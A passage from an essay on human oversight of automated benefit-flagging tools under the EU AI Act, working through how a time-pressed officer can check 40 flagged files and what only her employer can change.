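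The Act's critics also think it asks too little of the organisations that use these systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that these organisations need not carry out the oversight measures that suppliers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires them to follow the supplier's instructions and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. Article 26 also sets no minimum time for a decision, and telling an officer about the bias is of limited use if she has no time to check anything.

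These duties do not yet apply to programs that help decide who receives public benefits. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Twelve minutes per file

Suppose the benefits officer has an eight-hour day and 40 flagged files, so she can spend 12 minutes on each, and reading a file takes eight. If 30 of every 100 flags are wrong, about 12 of the 40 claimants have done nothing wrong. Four of those 12 files contain a visible mismatch, such as the wrong date of birth, which she catches by reading carefully. The other eight files look exactly like correctly flagged ones.

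She has four minutes left per file, or 160 minutes in all. Ringing a claimant and following up with the employer takes half an hour, so she can do this for five people. If she picks them at random from the remaining 36, she can expect to find about one false flag (5 × 8/36 ≈ 1.1). If she is good at picking doubtful cases, she might find three. By the end of the day she will have stopped the payments of at least five innocent people, despite doing her job well.

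Her employer could prevent most of these mistakes in two ways, but she has no authority to choose either. It could have the same enquiries made about all 36 claimants, which would take 18 hours on top of the reading and require about three officers for work it now gives to one. Or it could keep paying people until they have had a fortnight to respond, though it would then overpay some of them.

| Duty | What she can do herself | What only her employer can do |
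|---|---|---|
| Know how the program fails | Learn the guidance she receives | Measure the errors and tell staff about them |
| Notice unusual cases | Compare the flag with the names and dates in the file | Show her the records behind the flag |
| Have a reason of her own | Write down the fact that supports the decision | Allow time to contact claimants |
| Raise doubts | Report false flags and any pattern in them | Investigate the reports and correct the program |
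| Refuse or stop | Decline to approve a flag she believes is false | Make refusals count and not punish her for them |

Formal authority to override a tool can achieve little without the employer's help. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result. But according to the European Union paper, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

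A claimant may also want more than a correct result. Susienka argues that when a decision is as grave as refusing life-saving treatment, the person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what it means for their particular life and who tells them about it. Losing a month's rent money is less grave, but it can lead to eviction. The officer cannot have that conversation with 40 people in a day, but she can have it with the five she rings and tell the others how to appeal.

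She can also be honest about what she has done, which takes almost no time. If the form asks her to confirm that she has reviewed the evidence, and she hasn't, she should write that she has seen only the score. A false confirmation would lead the claimant, and anyone who later handled an appeal, to believe that somebody had already checked for mistakes.
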